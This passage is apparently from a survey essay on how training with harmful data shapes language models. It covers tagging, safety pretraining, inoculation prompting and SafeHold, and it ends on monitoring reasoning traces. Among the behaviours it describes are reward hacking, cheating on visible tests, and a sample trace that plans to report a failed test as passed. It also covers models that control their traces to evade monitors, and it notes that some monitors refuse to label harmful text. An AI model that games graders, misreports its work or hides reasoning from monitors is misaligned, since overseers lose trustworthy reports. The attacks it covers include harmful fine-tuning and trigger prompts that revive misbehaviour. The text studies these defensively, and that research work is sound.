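The team measured how often a model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at the same prompt. With the non-toxic label in the prompt, INST reduced this rate by 61% on average, while replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones reduced it by only 17%. The gap was similar in models with 8.3 billion parameters (69.5% against 19.6%). Most of the benefit of INST disappeared when the team left the label out of the prompt. Labelled training therefore made the models easier to control but did much less to change their default output.

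Coarse labels worked better than precise ones. MEDA labeled every sample above the upper threshold with one number and every sample below the lower threshold with another. In the smallest model, this reduced the rate of toxic continuations by 36%, compared with 7% when using each sample's exact score.

The study also tested how well the models detected offensive or insulting posts. Filtering with replacement improved detection by 2.5% over ordinary training, and INST improved it by 1.3%. In the 8.3-billion-parameter models, INST was slightly ahead, at 12.7% against 11.5%. If a model needed toxic text to recognise toxicity, the labelled models should have done clearly better than the filtered ones. Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that the filtered models assigned lower probability to toxic sentences, which is close to Rathi and Radford's explanation of how a model can refuse medical questions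 after token filtering.

In another of the NVIDIA team's tests, though, removing whole toxic documents without replacing them reduced detection by 8%. Longpre and colleagues also removed whole documents without replacing them, so part of the harm they found may come from how they filtered. The two NVIDIA tests differed in both the size of the pieces removed and whether the team replaced them, so they don't show which difference mattered.

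### Banning the tag

*How to Control an LLM's Behavior* (Dearnaley, 2023), a forum post about the work of Korbak and colleagues, proposes extending conditional training to more serious behaviour. Under this proposal, the developer puts separate tags around passages that show deceit, power-seeking or criminality. A model trained on this text learns to write the deceit tag before it writes something deceitful. When the model is in use, the developer sets the probability of that tag to zero, so the model can't begin a deceitful passage.

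The developer can also record the tag's probability before setting it to zero. If a customer service model gives the deceit tag a probability of 0.001 for most of a conversation and then 0.4, the jump is a warning that something in the conversation is drawing the model towards deceit. The method needs classifiers that can find deceit in old web pages. Dearnaley considers this much easier than catching deceit that a highly capable AI system is trying to hide.

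Dearnaley also lists several weaknesses. Someone has to name every kind of bad behaviour in advance, and an AI system far more capable than people might invent new ones. A skilled attacker might find deceitful text that the model doesn't recognise as deceitful, in which case the ban has no effect. Every change to the tags requires more pretraining, which is slow and expensive.

People can also misuse a tag. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who starts a prompt with their toxic label will get toxic text. A company can block the label on its own servers, but people who download the model can still use the label. Anthropic has tested removable modules that hold dangerous knowledge, which avoid this problem because the developer can delete a module before releasing the model.

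### Rewriting the web

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels, commentary and refusals in one training recipe. They first trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 to rate web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then used it to filter 600 billion tokens. To miss as little harmful text as possible, they also had a larger language model rate each text and kept the higher of the two ratings.

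A language model then rewrote the texts rated 1 to 3, using 12 formats that included podcasts and classroom lectures. Each rewritten text was supposed to keep the facts and explain why the subject was sensitive. For example, the model turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens.

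The team considered texts rated 4 or 5 too harmful to rewrite in this way. It turned them into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. A language model then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson. A model trained on this material learned during pretraining to refuse, before it was trained as an assistant.

The recipe also used a tag for potentially unsafe content. The team inserted it at random points in harmful text, adding up to about 5% of the text's length. When the finished model writes, a search procedure uses the tag to avoid harm. At each step, the procedure extends several candidate texts by one token and calculates how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely, then keeps the remaining candidates to which the model assigns the highest probability.

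Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests or completed harmful text. They tested each model after pretraining, after post-training that included refusals, and again after fine-tuning on harmless maths problems.

| Stage of training | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with tag search |
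|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

After post-training, the models looked almost equally safe. Fine-tuning on maths then undid most of the ordinary model's safety training, while the model with safety pretraining and the tag search stayed below 10%. The search accounts for much of that difference, and someone who downloads the model can turn it off.

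The team added the parts of the recipe one at a time and measured compliance after the maths fine-tuning. Unfiltered web text gave the 38.8% in the table. Training on only the texts rated 0 raised the rate to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten texts lowered it to 33.6%, and adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%. The moral lessons reduced it further, to 23.0% according to the paper's chart or 20.0% according to its text. By either figure, this was the smallest of the three reductions, although the paper says the moral lessons brought the largest gain.

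The rate was about 8% when the tag was present during pretraining and about 30% when the team introduced it only in fine-tuning. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work better when they appear early in training.

General ability hardly changed. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.8% for the model trained on unfiltered text and 42.9% for the one trained on filtered text with all three additions. On 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the ordinary one.

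### Why the team rejected plain censorship

Maini and colleagues argue that the model trained only on safe text complied more often because it had never learned how to respond to harm. They compare their recipe to raising a child, whose teachers introduce violence and injustice while explaining why they are wrong. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) likewise warns that simply filtering out unsafe content can leave a model unable to handle unsafe inputs.

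The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is weak evidence for this, because a five-point gap between two small models could partly be chance and the safe texts also covered a narrower range of subjects. The stronger result is the fall to 23.0% after the team added the rewritten texts, refusals and moral lessons to the safe texts. That model was trained on little raw harmful text beyond what the classifier missed, yet it did better than the model trained on the unfiltered web. This supports teaching a model about harm, but it suggests that descriptions and refusals can do so without the original abuse.

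EleutherAI tested its distinction between knowledge and propensity by attacking a filtered model from Maini and colleagues. Fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples broke the model's safeguards almost as easily as those of a model trained on unfiltered data, and prompts containing a series of harmful examples worked substantially better on it than on the unfiltered model. EleutherAI describes the model only as trained on filtered data, so these results are probably better evidence about filtering than about the full recipe. EleutherAI also warns that results from such small models may not apply to large ones.

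EleutherAI then tried two ways of strengthening the models. Training them on replies that agreed to harmful requests but gave subtly wrong instructions did little to stop the attacks. Circuit breaking, with harmless replies as the target and harmful ones as the pattern to avoid, was effective. Harmful text therefore seems to have been more useful as a pattern to avoid than as one to learn.

### Learning from the worse answer

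Preference training uses harmful answers in a similar way. For each prompt with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO lowers the quantity

L = −log σ(β [log (p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log (p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))]),

where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training began. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

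If the chosen answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one becomes one-eighth as likely, the ratio of their probabilities rises by a factor of 16. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.56. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer became half as likely and the rejected one became 1/32 as likely. The method therefore teaches the model which answer is better, but doesn't guarantee that it will give the better answer more often.

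The rejected answer shows the model where the boundary lies between acceptable and harmful answers. If a user asks how to get into a locked car, the chosen answer might suggest calling a locksmith, while the rejected one explains how to break in unnoticed. Because both answers discuss locked cars, the model can't lower the loss just by avoiding the subject. A rejected answer full of nonsense would teach the model much less, since the model could learn to prefer any fluent reply.

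People can also write the rejected text in a pair. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes training preference models on public data, including Wikipedia vandalism that editors had reversed. The vandalised page can serve as the worse version and the restored page as the better one. After this extra stage, the preference models needed fewer human comparisons.

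Training a model to make harmful text less likely, without a better alternative to compare it with, can damage the model. Korbak and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which learns normally from good sentences but adds log(1 − p) to the training objective for each token in a bad one, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Maximising this term lowers p. The resulting model resisted hostile prompts about toxicity better than any other, but it became very bad at predicting the last word of ordinary passages, perhaps because toxic sentences consist mostly of common words also found in harmless ones.

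### Drafts that a model criticises itself

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model produces its own bad examples. The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will often answer harmful requests. The model writes an answer, criticises it according to a written principle, such as avoiding help with illegal acts, and then revises it. It can repeat the criticism and revision several times with different principles. Anthropic then fine-tunes a model on the final versions.

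In this stage, the harmful draft is used only to produce the revision. For a request to read a neighbour's email, for example, the first draft might explain how to steal the password. The criticism would be that this invades the neighbour's privacy, and the revision would be a refusal. Fine-tuning then pairs the original request with the revision alone, so the model doesn't learn to produce the harmful draft.

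In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model judges which one better follows a principle. The rest follows the earlier work by Bai and colleagues, except that an AI model replaces the crowdworkers, so the worse answer now directly affects training.

Constitutional AI depends on a model that can already write harmful answers and recognise what is wrong with them. Like refusal training, it leaves in place the knowledge used to write those answers. Conditional training also leaves the model able to write the kind of text labelled "bad". Marking harmful text as wrong is therefore better suited to insults and deceit than to weapons protocols.

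### Material that is illegal to hold

Some material is illegal to possess, so a developer can't lawfully keep it in a corpus, even with a warning tag. Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest case, and it mainly concerns models that process or produce images, including many current assistants.

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make an indecent photograph of a child. The offence covers realistic computer-generated images, and the courts treat downloading as making. Possession is a separate crime under the Criminal Justice Act 1988. A person who had a legitimate reason for possessing an image may have a defence, but the main defence for making one is limited to work such as preventing or investigating crime. A company that tests whether its model will produce such an image therefore risks committing the offence of making one.

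In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to address this. It would allow ministers to authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate abuse imagery. The proposal covered supervised testing but did not give developers a general right to train models on the material.

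US federal law prohibits knowing possession of child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real ones. As of 2025, the law had no general exception for AI research or testing. A narrow defence protects someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. Online service providers that become aware of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which can share digital fingerprints of known images with providers. A developer can use these fingerprints to find and remove copies from a corpus without building its own collection of the images.

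A model probably doesn't need to be trained on harmful material to refuse it. Assistants routinely decline requests for sexual images of children, even though these laws bar developers from training them on such images. They can learn what the request means from laws, news reports and examples of refusals. Recognising the images is harder, and a fingerprint only works for files that someone has already identified. For new images, a developer can rely on a separate classifier built by an organisation with legal permission to handle the material, so the main model doesn't need to be trained on any.

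A model may still be able to produce child sexual abuse images even if none were in its training data. An image generator might combine what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. A developer can reduce this risk by removing the pornography as well, but needs to test the model to know whether that worked. The strongest case for lawful access to illegal material is therefore for testing, where a few authorised people can examine what a model produces without adding it to the training data.

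## Asking for bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting uses an ordinary instruction where conditional training uses tags. The developer adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, keeps the bad answers as they are, and leaves the request out when the model is in use. The aim is for the model to behave badly only when asked.

The method is meant for data that filtering can't clean up. For example, a company might have thousands of well-explained programming answers that contain security flaws. Deleting every flawed answer would also delete most of the good explanations.

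### Capital letters without the Spanish

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the method on two harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with correct answers written in Spanish, entirely in capital letters. The model learned both habits and also showed both in unrelated conversations.

The team then tried to teach the capitals without the Spanish, although every training example had both. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example and trained as before. When they tested the model without the instruction, it almost never used Spanish and still often wrote in capitals. When they trained with an instruction about capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish in ordinary letters.

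The wanted habit didn't always carry over fully. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, inoculating against Spanish produced capitalised English in 75% of answers when the test prompt asked for brevity, but in only 35% when it didn't. Inoculating against capitals produced ordinary Spanish in at least 96% of answers with or without that request.

### Why the default changes less

A model calculates a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability p of each token in the example answer. At each step, it raises that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, so a token that already has a high probability gets only a small increase.

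Suppose an answer begins with a Spanish word. Without an instruction, the model might give that word a probability of 0.01, and training would push the model towards the word with a strength proportional to 0.99. With an instruction to speak Spanish, the probability might be 0.9, and the push would be proportional to only 0.1. The capitals are still unexpected, so training keeps pushing the model towards them.

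Tan and colleagues saw this pattern when they tracked probabilities during training. In the model inoculated against Spanish, capitalised English answers quickly became very likely, while the probability of ordinary Spanish answers soon levelled off.

They also tested whether the instruction's effect depends on what the model already associates with it. They first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" was weaker than a direct request for capitals. In a similar experiment where Alice spoke German, the instruction had no protective effect if they hadn't first taught the model about Alice.

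### Four kinds of flawed data

In the same month, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published the same idea, also under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. They tested it on four tasks where the training data taught a useful skill together with a bad habit.

| Model | Skill | Bad habit | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing Python code | Returning the answer to the one visible test | More correct programs, less cheating |
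| Llama 3 8B | Rating restaurant reviews | Giving high ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | Best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user | Less agreement with wrong answers, slightly worse maths |
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing persuasive replies | Insulting the other person | Fewer insults, slightly more persuasive |

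The most surprising result is in coding, where every training answer was a cheat that would pass the visible test and fail others. With two of the four instructions tried, the model still wrote correct programs more often than before training. Wichers and colleagues think it learned code syntax and instruction-following from the cheats without learning to cheat.

Instructions unrelated to the bad habit, such as a ban on a different programming language, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing. The team also added the instructions to clean data and found no significant loss of skill, so a developer doesn't have to know exactly which examples are bad. However, the model trained on clean forum replies became worse at following instructions in general.

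### Choosing the instruction

Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection against it afterwards. The correlation was 0.57 for cheating (tested in another model, Mixtral), 0.57 for agreeing with the user, 0.69 for insults and 0.90 for restaurant reviews. A developer can therefore try many instructions on a model and choose a strong one before training it.

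They explain this with a simple model, which in slightly different notation is

rate after training = b₀ + k(d − bₛ).

Here b₀ is how often the untrained model shows a behaviour with an ordinary prompt, and bₛ is how often it does with the added instruction. The training data push the rate towards d, and k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

Suppose a model ordinarily cheats 5% of the time, every training example contains a cheat, and k is 1. If an instruction makes the model cheat 80% of the time before training, the formula predicts an ordinary rate after training of 5 + (100 − 80) = 25%. Without an instruction, bₛ equals b₀, so the predicted rate is 5 + (100 − 5) = 100%. If the instruction already made the model cheat every time, the predicted rate would stay at 5%.

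If the instruction also brings out the skill the developer wants to teach, the model learns less of it from training. Wichers and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training prevented the model from becoming brief by default and preserved most of the playfulness. But when the replies were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy, because playful replies tend to be empathetic.

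The formula doesn't explain every result. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, so the formula predicts that none would give protection, but some worked well. In the greatest common divisor task, three instructions produced a lot of agreement but gave little protection.

Small changes of wording can also greatly affect how well an instruction works. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Tan and colleagues found that "You are malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" was much less effective. A developer therefore has to test candidate instructions, and to know what the bad behaviour is before writing them.

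### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" when training models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art. The instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still wrote insecure code when given programming tasks.

They think the same mechanism explains why GPT-4o stayed largely aligned after training on requests for insecure code that mentioned a security course. When they told a model trained this way that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class, a small fraction of its answers became misaligned. The original model showed no such change.

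*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, tested inoculation in the kind of reinforcement learning that produces commercial models. Telling the model that reward hacking (cheating on a grader) was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). This is stronger evidence for developers than the experiments with artificial data, because reward hacking is a problem they already face.

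Reinforcement learning creates a difficulty that fine-tuning doesn't. The model writes its own answers, so an instruction that permits cheating can encourage it to look for more ways to cheat. Recontextualization avoids this by using different prompts for writing and learning:

1. The model writes an answer y to an ordinary prompt x.
2. The grader scores the answer.
3. Training updates the model as if it had written y in response to x′, a version of the prompt that asks for the bad behaviour.

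For example, a model asked to repair a program might pass the tests by cheating. Training would then reinforce that answer as if the model had been asked to "make the tests pass, even if the program doesn't work". Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues introduced the method in October 2025, and Tan and colleagues describe it as effective against specification gaming, which includes reward hacking.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, proposed describing the grader's flaws in the training prompt instead of asking for bad behaviour. For example, the prompt might describe the grader as favouring conservative articles. When the model is later used, the prompt describes the grader as unbiased.

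A model trained on politically slanted articles labelled in this way gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the decline. In an arithmetic task that rewarded agreement with the user, the method cut agreement with wrong answers from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, but three of the nine training runs showed no improvement.

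### When the behaviour comes back

The inoculated behaviour remains in the model, and the training instruction can bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning that led models to identify as Adolf Hitler. The researchers inoculated some models with an instruction to answer personal questions as a famous 20th-century person might. These models never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so 90% of the time with it.

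An attacker might guess such an instruction, but harmless prompts can also bring the misbehaviour back. When the researchers used a vaguer instruction about adopting an unexpected character, misaligned answers fell from 11% to 6%. Telling these models to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character then significantly increased misalignment. Riché and colleagues found that "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could also bring misbehaviour back, as could harmless sentences that used some of the same words.

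*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why some prompts revive the behaviour. These prompts tended to put the model into an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the effect better than the prompts' wording or general meaning did. The study covered two behaviours in one family of models and didn't test whether changing the internal state would stop the behaviour.

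Wanted traits can become tied to the instruction too. If every training example contains the request for bad behaviour, none shows the wanted behaviour without it. Which tokens developers include in the training loss may also matter. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that training on every token, including those in the prompt, made inoculation suppress accompanying traits more strongly than training on the answer alone.

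### Leaving some examples clean

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tried to fix both problems with stratified inoculation, which shows the model some good behaviour without the inoculation instruction. The developer takes a small set of examples that clearly lack the bad habit, gives them varied ordinary prompts and repeats them often. All the other examples keep the instruction.

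The team tested six pairs of habits in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One model, for instance, was supposed to learn technical financial vocabulary without learning to give harmful financial advice. Only 5% of the examples were clean, but the team repeated them until they made up 25% of training.

The method reduced unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts in every pair and, on average, preserved more of the wanted behaviour than standard inoculation. It also lowered emergent misalignment in all three tests with harmful advice. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation instruction helped less, so part of the gain came from the ordinary prompts.

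Bad examples missorted into the clean set caused noticeably more unwanted behaviour, while clean examples left among the inoculated ones did little harm. A developer can therefore leave doubtful examples out of the clean set. However, the team knew which examples were clean because it had created them. A classifier working on real data might repeatedly miss the same subtle problem.

### Adapters instead of instructions

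Inoculation prompting is also less effective for behaviour that no instruction can bring out. If a model refuses to write hate speech even when the training prompt requests it, the hateful answers in the training data remain unexpected, and training still teaches the model to produce them.

Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra adjustable numbers attached to a model:

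1. They trained one adapter on examples of only the bad behaviour.
2. They attached it, kept it fixed, and trained a second adapter on data that mixed good and bad behaviour.
3. They discarded the first adapter and kept the second.

The first adapter already produces the bad behaviour, so training pushes the second less towards learning it. A random adapter of the same size gave almost no protection, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the result.

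The method worked in three tests where instructions couldn't bring out the behaviour. In one, the team trained a model on French text written in a cipher the model didn't know. The model still learned the cipher when given an inoculation instruction, but with an inoculation adapter it learned some French without reliably learning to use the cipher. This suggests adapters might stop a model from learning new skills as well as bad habits, although a letter-shifting cipher is much simpler than the knowledge needed to make a weapon.

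With the basic adapter, no new prompts unexpectedly revived bad behaviour in three further tests. An automated search for such prompts also found no significant increase in misalignment. But the basic adapter preserved less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting. More complicated versions preserved more of it but also created some unexpected triggers. Results varied widely across the nine main tests, so the size of any overall advantage is uncertain.

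### A quarantine token

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to create a safer trigger by adding a new token to the model's vocabulary and using midtraining to give it a meaning. The training documents described a quarantine mode, marked by the token, in which AI systems could misbehave for research while remaining safe elsewhere. Since the token had no earlier meaning, ordinary prompts seemed less likely to activate the mode by accident. A developer could also prevent the model from writing the token.

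They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They then taught it to chat and fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, using a prompt that put it in quarantine mode. Finally, they tested it without the token.

On questions similar to the training data, the model misbehaved 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't seen the documents. On a wider set of tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over. Standard inoculation prompting did better on questions like the training data and about equally well on the wider tests.

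The token didn't fully contain the behaviour. The prompt "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode", which uses the ordinary word instead of the token, raised misbehaviour from 21% to 51%. Prompts with "sandbox" and "simulation" also raised it. These prompts had almost no effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice.

More documents didn't always help. In a separate series of runs, misbehaviour on questions like the training data rose from 26% with 300 million tokens of documents to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model may retain the descriptions of bad behaviour better than the condition attached to them. The method also gave inconsistent results in a 30-billion-parameter model. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broad misbehaviour but not risky advice.

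Results were more encouraging with reinforcement learning that rewarded only harmful advice. The model midtrained on the full mix of documents stayed close to zero misbehaviour under an ordinary prompt in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the reward also covered following precise formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better, and those instructions became a cue for bad behaviour in the midtrained models.

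### Does this teach obedience to bad instructions?

Inoculation trains a model on thousands of examples that pair a request for bad behaviour with an answer that complies. This is the opposite of refusal training, so it might make models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The evidence is mixed on whether inoculation makes models more likely to behave badly when asked. Wichers and colleagues found that it made two of the six models they tested more likely to follow instructions requesting the bad behaviour. One of the two, Qwen 2.5, also complied more often with unrelated harmful requests. Other models showed no significant change or complied slightly less, and the model trained on insulting replies became less insulting even when told to be mean. Tan and colleagues saw a small rise in harmful answers that could have been due to chance.

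How serious the problem is depends on what the developer inoculates against. A model that writes code to pass only one test when a programmer asks for it does little harm, but a model that learns to write malware on request is much more dangerous, because some users will ask for it. Both October 2025 papers suggest teaching refusals as well. Tan and colleagues would inoculate before safety training, and Wichers and colleagues would add examples in which the model refuses harmful instructions.

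Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested two ways of weakening the inoculation instruction. They replaced up to half of the bad answers under the instruction with clean ones, which reduced the bad behaviour roughly in proportion. They also trained models to misbehave only when the instruction came with a password. Wrong passwords brought out much less of the behaviour than the right one. A company that hosts the model could delete the password from users' messages before they reach the model.

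### Protecting refusals during harmful fine-tuning

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models face a different threat. A customer may submit harmful requests paired with helpful answers to make the model stop refusing. Inoculation is poorly suited to this threat because the customer could include the inoculation instruction in later prompts.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, from November 2026, introduces a defence called SafeHold that practises refusals throughout the customer's training. Before training starts, the company chooses eight harmful requests and one standard refusal. Each training step then lowers

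L = L_data + 0.6 · D(p‖q) + L_refusal.

L_data is the usual loss on the customer's examples. For the eight harmful requests, q is the original model's set of probabilities for the first token of its reply, and p is the current model's. D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary, is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. L_refusal is the loss on every token of the standard refusal.

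The last term is included because a model can begin to refuse and then comply. After fine-tuning a coding model on harmful examples, the researchers looked at 32 requests where the model was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal. It went on to write harmful content in 22 of those cases.

SafeHold was tested on five models, each fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples. On average, the models complied with 95% of harmful coding requests without a defence and 23% with SafeHold. The protected models also had a success rate about 10 percentage points higher on ordinary programming problems, and they refused fewer than 3% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

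The study also compared how well models recognise harm with how often they refuse it. After fine-tuning without a defence, three models complied with about 97–98% of the requests in one benchmark. Yet probes fitted to their later layers still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time.

SafeHold doesn't require the company to identify harmful examples or describe the bad behaviour in advance. But it directly trains the model only to refuse harmful requests, so the model may still learn to flatter users or cheat on tests when asked for ordinary help. A company worried about those habits would still need something like inoculation.

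## What counts as a harmful thought

A reasoning model can write about a harm at length in its trace and still refuse the request. Whether a developer should mind depends on what the trace contains, who can read it and how much it influences the answer.

### Four things a trace may contain

Suppose a user asks how to take a parcel from a neighbour's doorstep unnoticed. The model's reasoning trace might read, "This is theft, even if the parcel is small, so I should decline." Here the model mentions harm in order to judge it. A developer has no reason to object, because the reasoning explains the refusal and wouldn't help anyone steal.

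The trace might instead contain usable harmful detail, such as "The doorbell camera covers the path, so someone could come along the side wall." If the model then refuses, the user sees this detail only if the trace is visible. Such detail may even help the model, which sometimes has to work out how a request could cause harm before it can judge how serious the harm would be. The stakes are low with parcel theft, but a logged trace containing a weapons protocol is one more copy that someone could steal, so the developer has good reason to object even if the answer is safe.

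A trace can also contain a plan to comply, such as "I'll explain how to do it and add that theft is illegal." Even if the model then drops the plan and refuses, another user who asks the same thing may get the explanation, because a model's output is partly random. The plan is therefore evidence about the model's propensity to comply, whatever the final answer was.

A model can intend harm even when the request is harmless. Suppose a user asks a model to test her website, and the trace reads, "The test failed, but I'll report a pass because she probably won't check." This is the most worrying of these examples, even though the sentence would be safe to publish, because a readiness to deceive could appear in any task. If the model then reports the failure honestly, the developer would want to know why it changed course. A trace that reads "I could report a pass, but that would be a lie" is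 harmless because the model mentions the same act only to reject it.

A rule based on vocabulary would wrongly flag the refusal because it contains the word "theft", and would miss the false test report because it contains no alarming words.

### Private thoughts and written reasoning

People rarely blame someone for a violent thought that passes without consequence, and criminal law generally punishes conduct, not thoughts alone. One reason is that people don't choose all their thoughts. Another is that thinking about a temptation can help a person resist it. Both reasons apply fairly well to models, because a model that learned from the web will produce some ugly ideas, and it can't easily assess a request without describing it.

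But a trace is written output, which the developer can store, search or show to users. In that respect it is more like a page of notes than a private thought. People also object to policing thoughts because it would require intolerable surveillance, but that objection is weaker when the developer already has the text on its servers.

The trace also helps to cause the answer. If x is the request, r a trace and a an answer, then

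p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r), summed over every possible trace r.

Suppose a model writes a plan to comply in 10% of its traces for a given request. It complies 80% of the time after writing one and 1% of the time otherwise. Overall it complies in 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 1% = 8.9% of cases, and about 90% of those follow a plan. If the model complied equally often after every trace, the plan would have no effect on the answer. Researchers have to measure which of these two cases a real model is closer to.

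### Displayed, summarised and hidden traces

If users can read the whole reasoning trace, usable detail in it does as much damage as it would in the answer, even if the model then refuses. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full traces, while companies that host their own models can choose what to show.

According to Anthropic's documentation, developers never see Claude's raw chain of thought. They get a summary or, with a setting called "omitted", an empty field. The system also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer's program sends back to continue a longer conversation. Anthropic says a different model writes the summary, and the model doing the thinking doesn't see it. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, returned its full reasoning.

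In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic said that summaries keep the benefits of extended thinking while "preventing misuse". Misuse could mean extracting harmful detail or copying the reasoning to train a rival model. That version also said the first few lines of the output were more detailed than the rest. A summary can therefore still expose harmful detail from early in the trace if the summarising model repeats it.

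OpenAI hid the raw traces of its first reasoning models from users, partly so that it could monitor the traces without first training the models to make them look acceptable. Monitoring systems can still read hidden traces, which OpenAI describes as a useful source of safety signals. OpenAI has tested how well models can control their traces in ways that would make monitoring harder. Larger models had more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and additional post-training. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at present. But it also found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its trace than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a reason to keep testing.

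Hiding a reasoning trace protects against only one danger, that users might read harmful detail. A plan to comply with a harmful request or an intention to deceive is just as serious when users can't see it. Outside researchers can't read the trace to find it, and a summary may leave out the sentence that revealed it, so the developer has most of the responsibility for checking.

### Labelling harmful reasoning sentence by sentence

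Checking a trace requires distinguishing the different things it might contain. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 56,931 labelled sentences from 1,018 traces, produced by four open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The benchmark includes only traces that an earlier project had rated harmful or partly harmful, so researchers can use it to study how harmful reasoning unfolds but not how common it is.

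Each sentence has one of 16 labels, which fall into three groups: harmful (68.9% of sentences), neutral (22.6%) and resisting harm (8.5%). The most common label, at 39%, was for sentences that supply harmful knowledge. Sentences that explain away the user's motive made up 1.4%, and those that notice a reason to refuse and then override it made up 0.5%. The labels cover judging harm, giving usable detail and planning to comply, but not a model's own intention to do harm, because the benchmark is about how models respond to harmful requests.

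A sentence's label can depend on what the model does next. "This activity is illegal" counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, but as "performative safety" if it goes on to help. Eight people labelled 691 sentences and agreed fairly well, with scores of 0.74 and 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set, reading each sentence with its whole trace as context.

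Kakkar and colleagues then looked for the first sentence in each trace that carried out part of the harmful task. All but 12 traces contained such a sentence. In 70% of those that did, the five sentences before it contained neither a warning nor a justification. A monitor that flags a trace only once the model justifies helping would therefore miss the start of most of these cases.

The team also tested how well automated monitors could assign the labels, using macro F1. This score runs from 0 to 1, counts every label equally, and is high only if a monitor finds most examples of each label with few false alarms. Probes scored above 0.85 when separating harmful sentences from safe ones, but between 0.46 and 0.50 when assigning all 16 labels. The best general-purpose language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.56 by reading the text, and a small model fine-tuned on the benchmark reached 0.64.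 In one set-up, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no usable label for about a third of the sentences. Kakkar and colleagues attribute many such failures to models refusing to process harmful text, so refusal training can make a model less effective as a monitor.

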